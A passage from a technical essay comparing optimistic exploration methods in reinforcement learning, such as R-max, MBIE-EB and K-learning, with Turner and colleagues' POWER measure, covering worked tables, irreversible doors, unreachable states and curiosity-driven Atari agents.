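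These values are harder to compute than R-max's because whether a state still has its bonus depends on where the agent has been. The planner has to track the set of visited states as well as the current state, and with ten outcomes there can be up to 1,024 such sets. MBIE-EB avoids this problem by holding its bonuses fixed while it plans, so its plans don't account for the bonuses running out.

### How optimism fades

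The procedures differ most in how they respond to evidence. The table tracks their values for a dead end, where the only action is to stay and it gives no reward, so the true value is 0. Procedures that use a threshold m have m = 100, Q-learning has α = 0.1, and MBIE-EB has β = 1.

| Number of stays | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with optimistic initial values | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
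| R-max | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V-MAX | 10 | 9.99 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Optimistic initial model | 10 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| MBIE-EB | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

V-MAX is Rao and Whiteson's modification of R-max. It is optimistic only about the trials still missing, so after n trials it gives the ceiling a weight of 1 − n/m and the evidence a weight of n/m. They motivate it with a state that has two actions, one that gives no reward and one that always gives the maximum. R-max can't tell these actions apart until it has tried one of them m times, whereas V-MAX prefers the better action after trying the worse one once.

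The distance formula is exact only when known actions add no optimism, as in R-max. In the optimistic initial model, every known action still adds some, so the formula becomes accurate only as the counts along the route grow large. While all counts are equal, the model gives every state the same value, as MBIE-EB does.

For R-max, the value depends heavily on m, the number of times an action must be tried before its estimates are trusted. The threshold in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof is far too large to use. With four states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, it is about 4.1 billion trials of each action. Rao and Whiteson instead chose m by experiment.

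An optimistic learner stays optimistic about an action if it can never observe the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the learner assume the worst possible reward until it observes the real one. This pessimism alone would discourage the learner from trying actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to observe. The method therefore alternates between two copies of MBIE-EB, the second of which seeks out rewards the learner has not yet observed. If the learner can never observe a reward, its estimate of that reward ends at the lowest possible value instead of the highest.

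### RiverSwim and SixArms

Szita and Lőrincz's 2008 tests show how much these differences matter in practice. In RiverSwim, the reward per step is 5 at the downstream end and 10,000 at the upstream end, and an agent swimming upstream slips back one position 10% of the time. In SixArms, the agent must find the right action in a reward room before it collects any reward there. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. E³, the predecessor of R-max, explicitly decides at each stage whether to explore or exploit.

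| Total reward, in millions | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| E³ | 3.02 | 1.62 |
| R-max | 3.01 | 2.82 |
| MBIE | 3.17 | 9.21 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 | 9.49 |
| Optimistic initial model | 3.20 | 10.01 |

On SixArms, the three algorithms that learn from every trial collected more than three times as much reward as R-max. The differences among those three are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals of the optimistic initial model and MBIE-EB overlap.

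In SixArms, a threshold can make the learner miss the rarest win, which comes up on average once in a hundred pulls. With a threshold of m = 100 pulls, there is a 37% chance that the learner marks that machine as known without ever seeing it win. It would then permanently treat the machine as one that never wins. A higher m makes this less likely but adds pulls on machines already found to be poor.

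The convergence proof for the winning algorithm requires an R_max well above the largest real reward, but Szita and Lőrincz chose the value for each task by a rough search. For RiverSwim they settled on 2,000, a fifth of the actual reward at the upstream end. For FlagMaze, where the agent collects flags on its way to a goal, they set R_max to 0.005. The learner's reward there levelled off at about 1,170 per phase, compared with about 1,890 for the optimal policy. The low R_max may have let the learner settle on a policy before it had found all the flags.

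Rao and Whiteson ran SixArms again for 25,000 steps. V-MAX matched MBIE-EB in total reward, and both did far better than R-max. They also built a task called Anchor, in which three states give steady but mediocre rewards. The best action in each of these states gives no reward itself and only occasionally leads to the state with the highest reward. MBIE-EB did clearly worse than V-MAX on this task because the mediocre rewards outweighed its shrinking bonuses. Learning from every trial does not explain the difference, since V-MAX does the same and also collected far more reward than R-max.

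### Optimism with neural networks

All of these procedures keep a separate entry for each action in each state, which is impossible when states are camera images or joint angles. A neural network estimates values for such states by generalizing from the ones it has seen. If its estimates all start high, training on outcomes worse than those estimates also lowers them for unvisited states. *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control* (Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the optimism from simple attempts at optimistic initialization quickly disappears in this way.

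Their remedy is to keep the optimism outside the network. They define the "knownness" κ of an action in a state, which is 1 if the learner has tried exactly this before and falls towards 0 with distance from its nearest experience. The value it acts on is a blend:

Q⁺ = κ · Q + (1 − κ) · Q_max

Here Q is the network's estimate and Q_max is an upper bound such as R_max/(1 − γ). Knownness is 1/(1 + (x/x₀)²), where x is the distance to the nearest experience and x₀ is the distance at which Q and Q_max have equal weight. One trial makes an action fully known, which suits the mostly predictable control tasks for which Lobel and colleagues designed the method.

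In the test maze, the agent has 50 steps to reach a corner that an optimal agent reaches in about 25. This method covered the maze in roughly half as many episodes as the strongest rival and first reached the goal nearly 300 episodes earlier. An earlier method that built the optimism into the network's starting values did not reach the goal within 2,000 episodes.

The result depends on a good measure of distance. In a maze, straight-line distance can make two points on opposite sides of a wall look almost identical, so experience on one side reduces optimism about the other. The distance d in R-max's formula avoids this problem because it counts moves the agent can make.

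## How to compare the two rankings, state by state

POWER averages over many tasks, while an optimistic learner solves a single imagined task. The two resulting rankings of states could still be similar if most tasks favour the same states. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier speculation that a state's optimal value correlates strongly across reward functions.

### Counting pairs of states

The most direct test is to check whether both measures put every pair of states in the same order. The table does this for the robot's building without the hatch. POWER uses uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.9. The R-max values assume that the maximum reward is 1, that all known rewards are zero, and that the robot starts again in the hall after each attempt. "Only the closet untried" means that the robot has neither opened the closet door nor stayed inside, and the label for the roof works the same way.

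| | Closet | Hall | Landing | Roof | Pairs ordered as in POWER | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.50 | | |
| R-max, nothing tried | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R-max, only staying on the landing untried | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| R-max, only the closet untried | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| R-max, only the roof untried | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
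| R-max, everything tried | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four states form six pairs. POWER ranks five of them and ties the sixth, the closet and the roof. When the last untried action is staying on the landing, where the robot has a choice, R-max agrees with POWER on four of the five ranked pairs. When the last untried action is at the roof, R-max reverses as many pairs as it orders the same way. The graph and its POWER are the same in every row, so the agreement depends on which actions the robot hasn't tried.

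Ties need separate treatment, because counting them as agreement would make a learner that knows nothing look like a perfect match.

### The hub and the corridor

Multiplying R-max values by (1 − γ)/R_max puts them on the same scale as POWER, so their maximum is 1. The next table compares a hub with k terminal outcomes to the position just outside a corridor of k states. In both cases, the agent has k new states ahead and has not yet tried any actions.

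| New states ahead | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of the hub | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| POWER outside the corridor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-max value of the hub | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R-max value outside the corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-visit value of the hub | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-visit value outside the corridor, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

With one new state, the hub and the corridor are the same graph, so every measure ties them. With two or more, POWER ranks the hub higher and a first-visit bonus ranks the corridor higher, at every discount rate above 0. The rankings differ because POWER counts the futures the agent can choose among, while the bonus counts the new states it will pass through.

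The reversal depends on how the bonus handles repeated visits. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a related bonus that adds 1 for each visit to an action that hasn't been tried enough, up to a fixed total per episode. The planner only has to track how much bonus it has collected, which takes far less memory than recording every state visited. But because repeated visits to the same action count, an agent can enter one unfamiliar dead end, stay there, and collect as much as it would by walking down the corridor. The hub and the corridor therefore tie under this bonus when the agent has tried nothing in either.

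### Averaging over what the learner knows

The hub's R-max value is 1 while any of its outcomes is unknown, however many there are, but a hub with more outcomes can keep that value for longer. Suppose the learner explores the k outcomes one at a time and finds no reward. It passes through k + 1 stages, from k unknown outcomes down to none, and the hub's value is 1 in every stage except the last, when it is 0. The average over stages is k/(k + 1), which equals the hub's POWER under uniform IID rewards.

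The match does not hold in the corridor. The entrance to a ten-state corridor also has eleven stages, because the learner has nine moves and one final stay to learn. Its R-max value falls by a tenth of its current value at each stage until the last, when it drops to zero. The average is 0.59, compared with a POWER of 0.50.

A second way of averaging gives a more general result. Suppose each of the hub's outcomes is independently unknown with probability p, and the known ones pay nothing. The hub's value is 0 only if all k outcomes are known, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its average value is therefore

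1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The hub's POWER follows the same formula when each state's reward is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, because the agent gets 1 unless all k outcomes have reward 0. For p = 0.1, both quantities are 0.10 with one outcome, 0.19 with two, 0.65 with ten, and nearly 1 with a hundred.

The two rankings agree because an optimistic learner assigns a reward of 1 to whatever it doesn't know and, in this setup, a reward of 0 to whatever it does. If what it doesn't know is random, the reward function it imagines is a random draw from the distribution that defines POWER. Averaging over what the learner might not know is then the same calculation as averaging over reward functions.

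This argument works in any graph if the learner knows where every action leads and is unsure only about rewards. For each possible set of unknown states, we compute the optimal value with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, then apply the subtraction and rescaling from the definition of POWER. By definition, the average of the results over these sets is POWER with rewards of 0 and 1. A robot that has a complete floor plan but doesn't know which rooms contain anything useful is close to this case.

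In practice, though, what a learner doesn't know is seldom random, because it usually learns about the places near its starting point first. On the three-by-three grid, a learner that starts in the centre and works outwards will try the corners last. When only actions in the corners are unknown, R-max gives the corners 10, the cells between them 9 and the centre 8.1. POWER ranks the cells in the opposite order, because the centre is closest to the rest of the grid.

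### Beyond the first unknown action

The identity also fails when the learner has to discover where its actions lead. R-max sends every unknown action to the same imaginary state, so its model treats them all alike, wherever they actually lead. It assigns a value of 10 to both an unopened door to a dead end and one to a hub with a hundred outcomes, although the states behind them have POWER of 0.50 and 0.99.

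This feature is older than R-max. In R-max's predecessor, E³, Kearns and Singh build a model that keeps the moves between well-known states and redirects all others to one absorbing state. Their exploration plan maximizes the probability of reaching that state within a fixed number of steps, T, and arriving earlier adds no value. If the nearest unknown action in a corridor is ten steps away, the exploration value is 1 when T is at least ten and 0 otherwise, whereas R-max's value declines smoothly with distance.

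The proofs that such learners are efficient also don't require any knowledge of what comes later. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), which extends R-max to tasks whose rewards depend on the agent's history, attributes each departure from what the agent knows well to the first unknown element it reaches. Each departure adds data, and the agent has a finite amount to learn, so the departures must eventually stop.

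The corridor shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose each of the ten actions in a ten-state corridor is independently unknown with probability 0.1, and known rewards are zero. If the nearest unknown action is d steps from the entrance, the value there is γᵈ on the scale where the ceiling is 1. The probability that the first d actions are known and the next is unknown is 0.9ᵈ × 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the average value of the entrance is therefore

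0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹) ≈ 0.46

When rewards are 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the corridor's entrance has a POWER of 0.10. A hub with two outcomes has 0.19 on both measures. So R-max on average ranks the corridor above the hub, while POWER ranks it below, this time without a first-visit bonus.

This happens because an agent in the real corridor spends only one step in each state before the last, so a good state along the way gives a single reward. In R-max's model, the first unknown action the agent takes gives the maximum reward forever. Each unknown action along the corridor therefore becomes a good place to end up, and the corridor starts to resemble a hub whose outcomes lie at increasing distances.

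As the learner becomes more patient and γ approaches 1, the corridor's average rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, the same as for a hub with ten outcomes. In a deterministic graph, a state from which the agent can reach N actions has an average R-max value of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ in this limit. The value depends on how many actions the agent can reach and try, regardless of how much choice it has about where it ends up.

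One detail of the original algorithm makes its values slightly sensitive to the number of alternatives again. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) restates R-max for ordinary Markov decision processes. After trying an action once, the learner records the reward it observed, but in its model the action still leads to the imaginary state until the learner has tried it enough times. In a discounted version with γ = 0.9, an action that gave no reward on its first trial is then worth 9, while an untried action is worth 10. A hub's value drops to 9 only after the learner has tried every door once, which takes longer with more doors.

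Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that does not know its surroundings, and their adjustment goes in the opposite direction. They replace the optimal plan for each reward function with the best plan the agent knows about. In their example, an agent has astronomically many actions in each state. Half the actions in the left state lead to one terminal outcome and half to another. In the right state, two actions each lead to a different outcome, and all the rest lead to a third.

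With uniform IID rewards and γ near 1, ordinary POWER is 2/3 for the left state and 3/4 for the right. But the agent is very unlikely ever to find the two special actions, and without them its achievable POWER in the right state is only 1/2. R-max gives both states the highest possible value for any practical length of time because both have untried actions, even though actions the agent doesn't understand add nothing to what it can currently achieve. As the agent learns, its achievable POWER rises towards ordinary POWER and its optimism declines.

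### A family that joins the two measures

POWER averages over reward functions, and a completely inexperienced optimistic learner in effect picks the most favourable one, where every state pays the maximum. A single formula covers both and everything in between:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · V)]

Here V is the optimal value of the state under a random reward function, with the same subtraction and rescaling as in POWER. E is the average over reward functions, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive number that sets the degree of optimism. The exponential gives extra weight to reward functions that give the state a high value. The formula approaches POWER as β approaches 0, and it approaches the maximum as β grows without limit, because only the most favourable reward functions then count.

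From a hub with one outcome, V is a single uniform draw, and the average of exp(βV) is (e^β − 1)/β. At β = 10 this is about 2,203, and dividing its logarithm, 7.70, by 10 gives 0.77. With two outcomes, V is the larger of two draws, and the average is 2 · [(β − 1)e^β + 1]/β², or about 3,965. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 10 again gives 0.83. The table adds other values.

| Outcomes | β near 0 (POWER) | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | β without limit |
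|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |

More outcomes give a higher value at every finite β, but the gaps shrink as β grows. The values for one outcome and two outcomes differ by 0.17 under POWER, by 0.06 at β = 10 and by less than 0.01 at β = 100. A learner with exact values would still prefer the larger hub, but one with noisy estimates might well miss such a small difference.

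The ranking stays the same among hubs because an extra outcome can only raise the best available reward, but it may change in other graphs. When V is normally distributed, the formula equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it favors variability as well as a high average. For example, suppose an agent at a fork chooses between two corridors of a hundred states each, with γ = 0.9. Each corridor's value is a weighted average of many rewards, so both are usually close to 0.5 and having the choice adds little. The fork's POWER is about 0.54, slightly above a dead end's 0.50. At β = 10, the formula gives only about 0.55 for the fork but 0.77 for the dead end, because the dead end's value depends entirely on one uncertain reward.

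A moderate amount of optimism can therefore reverse the POWER ranking even when the learner knows the whole map. At the extreme, every state has the same value, so there is no ranking and no reversal can occur.

We can follow a learner over time by replacing the fixed distribution of rewards with the learner's current beliefs. If the learner knows that nine of a hub's ten outcomes have zero reward, the formula gives about 0.50 when β is near 0 and approaches 1 as β grows, while the hub's POWER stays at 0.91.

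### K-learning

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduces an exploration method called K-learning. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it from experience. It converts each uncertain payoff into a "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed payoff it would accept instead. Given the agent's attitude to uncertainty, the certainty equivalent of a payoff X is τ · log E[exp(X/τ)], which is the joining formula with τ = 1/β.

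O'Donoghue chose the exponential because it is essentially the only form for which the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent payoffs is the sum of their certainty equivalents. This lets us compute values one step at a time, as in the ordinary recursion for optimal value. By the paper's formula, the agent becomes neutral towards uncertainty as τ grows without limit, and as optimistic as possible as τ approaches 0 from above. This contradicts the paper's description of the agent as neutral when τ approaches 0.

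K-learning differs from the joining formula at each choice. It replaces the largest action value in the ordinary recursion with τ · log Σ exp(K/τ), where the sum runs over the values K of the available actions. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the result is never below the largest K. O'Donoghue proves that, under assumptions about the agent's beliefs, the result is also never below the average optimal value according to those beliefs.

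This theorem is the closest published link between the two quantities, because POWER is computed from average optimal value. If the agent knows the map and starts out believing that rewards are IID and uniform, its K-value for a state is an upper bound on the average used to compute that state's POWER. But the bound can be tighter for some states than for others, so the theorem doesn't establish that K-values rank states in the same order as POWER.

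They do in the hub. If each visit to the hub is an episode with a single choice, and all the later reward from an outcome counts as one reward, the hub becomes a multi-armed bandit, which O'Donoghue treats separately. The K-value of a hub with k equally uncertain outcomes is then the K-value of a single outcome plus (log k)/β. The table gives the results for uniform rewards before any trials.

| Outcomes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
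|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Joining formula, β = 10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| K-learning, β = 10 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| K-learning, β chosen separately for each hub | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At β = 10, the K-value of a hub with a hundred outcomes is 1.23, although no outcome can give a reward above 1. O'Donoghue's remedy is to choose the β that minimizes the bound. For large hubs, the minimized bound is about 1 − 1/(2.7k), compared with 1 − 1/(k + 1) for POWER. A learner uses one β at a time for all the states in its environment, so the fixed-β row is the relevant one for comparing two hubs in that environment. The values in both rows rise with the number of outcomes, while R-max gives all these hubs the same value.

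K-learning is therefore a better candidate than R-max for an optimistic learner that really favors having more choices, and it also works on problems too large to store in a table. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) turns it into a game where one player improves the policy and the other adjusts τ. A neural network trained this way outperformed rival methods on DeepSea, a standard test of hard exploration.

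The resemblance to POWER is temporary, however. K-learning's bonus for an action is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried it. Once the agent is certain about its environment, and β is set to the value that gives the lowest bound, K-learning reduces to ordinary planning for the agent's actual task.

Thompson sampling comes even closer to POWER, though it isn't optimistic. An agent using it draws one environment at random from its beliefs and follows the best plan for that environment. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) notes that K-learning can approximate Thompson sampling. If the agent knows the map and believes that rewards are IID and uniform, each draw is a reward function of the kind used to compute POWER. The value the agent expects from a state, averaged over its draws, is then exactly that state's average optimal value.

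Even so, the probability that the agent takes an action is that action's optimality probability, because the agent takes whichever action is best for the reward function it has drawn. In the robot's building with the hatch, at γ = 0.9, it would go from the hall to the landing 65% of the time, although the closet has more POWER.

### A checklist for a new environment

1. Fix the discount rate, the reward distribution and what counts as a state. Any of these can change the POWER ranking, so a mismatch found under one choice may disappear under another.

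2. Ask whether the learner already knows where its actions lead. If only the rewards are unknown, and the unknown ones are scattered at random, optimistic values average out to POWER with rewards of 0 and 1. If the learner also has to discover the moves, expect R-max to ignore everything behind the first unknown action.

3. Identify the kind of optimism. R-max does not distinguish one untried door from a hundred, a first-visit bonus favours long routes through new states, and K-learning favours states with many uncertain alternatives.

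4. Look for long stretches without a choice. They add nothing to POWER under IID rewards, but they can raise both R-max values and first-visit values.

5. Mark the unknown actions at the stage of learning that matters. R-max prefers the states closest to them, so it will agree with POWER mainly where those states also offer the most choice.

6. If the graph is too large for exact POWER, look for forks whose branches never meet again. Turner and colleagues suggest using regularities in the layout, such as a set of similar rooms. A branch that leads to two of three identical rooms contains a copy of what a branch to the third room offers. For γ near 1 and most reward distributions, it leads to at least as much POWER.

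7. Compute both measures for every state and count the pairs in the same order, in the opposite order and tied. Do this at several stages of learning, with known rewards set to zero and then with the real ones. If the real rewards change the order, the learner's task is contributing to its preferences and exploration alone does not explain them.

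## What irreversible and unreachable states do to the comparison

### The unopened door

The hub with an unopened door has the widest gap between optimistic value and POWER. If the hub is surrounded by ten familiar rooms and rewards are uniform IID, its POWER is 12/13, compared with 1/2 for the terminal state behind the door.

The table compares POWER with R-max values at γ = 0.9. All known rewards are zero, and the agent has tried every action except opening the door and staying behind it.

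| State | POWER | R-max value |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.92 | 10 |
| Each of the ten rooms | 0.89 | 9 |
| Behind the door | 0.50 | 10 |

POWER ranks one state above the other in 21 pairs here. R-max gives the same order for ten of them, with the hub above each room. It reverses another ten, ranking the state behind the door above each room, where POWER ranks it below. In the remaining pair, R-max ties the hub with the state behind the door.

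Real rewards do little to keep the learner from opening the door. If the best reward it knows is b per step, staying with that reward is worth 10b, while R-max values opening the door at 10, so the learner leaves even a room with a reward of 0.99. Distance has a larger effect. With five known steps between the hub and the door, and no reward in the hub or along the way, the hub's value falls to 5.9, and the learner stays in any room with a reward above 0.59.

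The best of the eleven known rewards, for the hub and its ten rooms, averages 11/12, and the reward behind the door averages 1/2, so a learner that opens the door permanently loses an average of 5/12 per step. It ends up better off only one time in twelve. Even learning in advance what was behind the door would raise the average only from 11/12 to 12/13, a gain of 1/156.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible reward by its probability, would open the door only if b were below 1/2, because it could never come back to use what it learned. All eleven known rewards fall below 1/2 in only one environment out of 2,048. The optimistic learner opens the door in nearly all environments.

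The learner may also open the door early. If it starts with no experience, trusts a single trial and breaks ties at random, it will on average have tried only five or six of the eleven other actions in the hub before it opens the door. An agent that knows the graph and collects first-visit bonuses would instead visit all ten rooms first, because it would lose their bonuses by leaving, and then open the door to collect the last bonus.

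Always avoiding irreversible actions has a downside too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand, so no learner can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or help.

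### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a related result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* about agents that explore enough to do well in any environment. Their environments are much more general than Markov decision processes because the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, provided a computer could calculate the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never restarts.

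An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value obtainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the gap between these values to vanish on average over time. Both requirements are modest because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in a trap can satisfy them, since no other policy would do better from there.

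The theorem also requires Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, where 1 is the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the period it cares about.

Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An event remains accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The paper calls an agent "incapacitated" if it loses access to its own destruction. A person or an autopilot unable to destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities, though a chess program would have lost little.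 The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything.

The proof first shows that the agent must follow every plan infinitely often if the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring. Suppose it follows some plan only finitely many times. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent follows the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so in the second it never collects that reward, and its value stays below the optimum of 1. This contradicts the requirement that it do well in every computable environment. The agent must therefore also keep trying plans that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of doing so, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at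 most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The second environment resembles R-max's model of an unknown action. But R-max drops its optimism after m trials, while an agent that must do well in every environment can never drop it, because the next trial might always be the one that gives a reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover R-max. Cohen and colleagues note that optimism is weakly asymptotically optimal only in a restricted set of environments.

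The theorem covers an agent based on Thompson sampling, the method whose expected values came closest to POWER in the previous section. Because that agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, a slightly weaker version applies, and the agent either causes the event or stops having regular access to it.

R-max can survive some dangers that would eventually destroy a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. Suppose a machine gives no reward and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. With m = 100, R-max survives its 100 trials 37% of the time and then stops pulling. Stopping after m trials doesn't help with the unopened door, where the first trial is irreversible.

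A Bayesian agent can decide to stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and it fails, the agent's probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

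### Guarantees for optimistic learners

Guarantees for optimistic learners usually limit regret, the reward lost over T steps compared with the best policy. For UCRL2, regret grows no faster than D · S · √(AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the "diameter", the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. This bound grows with √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A terminal state makes D infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

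*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) states the underlying assumption that the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. If this assumption fails, a learner may enter a worse region out of ignorance and lose a fixed amount per step forever. In the unopened-door example, that amount is 5/12 on average, so the expected loss after 1,000 steps is more than 400 times the maximum reward for a single step.

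This assumption holds if every state can be reached from every other, but it can also hold when some can't. Dai and Walter replace the diameter with the amount by which rewards fall short of the maximum on the way from one state to another. This quantity can be finite even when some states are unreachable, if the agent can earn the maximum average reward wherever it is. Unreachable states then look no better than reachable ones, so optimism doesn't lead the agent to seek them out.

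The same assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other, makes POWER equal in all states at γ = 1. As γ approaches 1, the rescaled value in the definition of POWER approaches the best long-run average reward from the starting state. That average is the same for every starting state, because reward lost on the way to the best place doesn't affect the average over an endless run. This holds for each reward function, so it also holds after averaging over them. In the three-by-three grid, for example, POWER approaches 9/10 in every cell.

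The standard guarantees therefore apply where no state has more long-run power than another. They do not show whether optimistic learners gain or lose power where it can differ between states.

Some short-run differences remain when γ is below 1. Turner and colleagues' bound for neighbouring states implies that two states ten reversible moves apart differ in POWER by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

Long-run power differs only when a move closes off something the agent could otherwise have chosen, so irreversibility alone is not enough. No move in the forced corridor is reversible, but every state in it has the same POWER because they all lead to the same place.

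### States that no action can reach

An optimistic learner can also be misled by states it can never reach. Designers often describe a state with several variables, and some combinations of values never occur. In a standard taxi problem, where the state combines the positions of the taxi and passenger with the destination, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) shows that UCRL-type learners keep trying to reach such states. The learner has never visited them, so it assumes they give the maximum reward, and its confidence intervals never rule out a small probability of reaching them.

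The effect of that probability depends on γ. Suppose the hub's floor plan includes a sealed room, known rewards are zero, and the learner's data still allow a probability p that some action leads inside. As a fraction of the ceiling, the hub's optimistic value is

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For p = 0.01, this is 8% at γ = 0.9, 50% at γ = 0.99 and 91% at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the percentage approaches 100% for any p above zero, so an optimistic learner that maximizes average reward values the sealed room as much as an open one. The hub's POWER doesn't change, because the agent can never collect the sealed room's reward. R-max also avoids the problem, because after m trials it uses the observed frequencies, in which the sealed room has probability zero.

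Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, ignores a possible move to a never-visited state once the learner has tried the action often enough without getting there. After t steps, the threshold is about √(t/SA) tries, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In the taxi problem, which has six actions, that is about 18 tries after a million steps. The threshold rises with t, so the learner occasionally explores again in case the state is reachable but hard to get to. In their test, UCRL's regret grew in proportion to time, while TUCRL's regret grew more slowly as it learned. With the 100 unreachable states removed, the two algorithms performed similarly.

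Some of these returns are unavoidable, because failed attempts never completely distinguish an unreachable state from one the agent has a tiny chance of reaching. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both learn efficiently when the state is reachable and keep regret logarithmic in T when it isn't.

TUCRL still offers no protection against an untried action that leads to a trap, because its guarantee requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

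### Why curious agents learned to avoid dying

Experiments from 2018 on Atari games seem to point the other way. The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* earned reward for transitions they could not predict, and learned to avoid dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the wall of bricks to its original, uniform pattern, while a long rally produces patterns that are harder to predict.

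In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how the treatment of death affects exploration. Their agent earned a bonus for unfamiliar screens, based on one neural network's error in predicting the output of another, fixed network. They trained it without the game's own rewards on Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. In one version, the sum of future bonuses stopped at "game over", and in the other it continued into the next game. The agents found more rooms when it continued, and one run found 21.

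Burda and colleagues argue that an agent whose bonuses stop when it dies may become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. If the bonuses continue after death, the agent loses only the time it takes to replay familiar rooms.

Consider an R-max agent whose known rewards are all zero and which restarts after dying. Let d be the number of steps to the nearest untried action if the agent stays alive, and L the number of steps to the nearest one from the start. If dying takes one step, the agent values survival more than death when d < L + 1. For example, at γ = 0.99, with d = 3 and L = 40, survival is worth 97% of the ceiling and death 66%. But in a well-explored corner where d = 50 and L = 10, survival is worth 61% and death 90%, so the agent chooses to die because it can reach an untried action sooner from the start.

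R-max also has no reason to avoid death until it has learned what death does. The Atari agents had many chances to learn this, because both studies typically ran 128 copies of a game in parallel and the agent could die repeatedly in each one. An agent that opens the one-way door has no second attempt in which to apply what it learned.

Even experienced agents sometimes put themselves in danger. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seen few of them.

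A restart also changes POWER. If the state behind the door returned the agent to the hub after one step, that state's POWER at γ = 0.9 would rise from 0.50 to about 0.88, nearly the same as a room's. R-max would open the door m times, learn that doing so yields little reward, and stop. The Atari games had the same structure, since every death led back to the start. The agents' caution therefore shows only that curiosity can favour survival when death wastes time.

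### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

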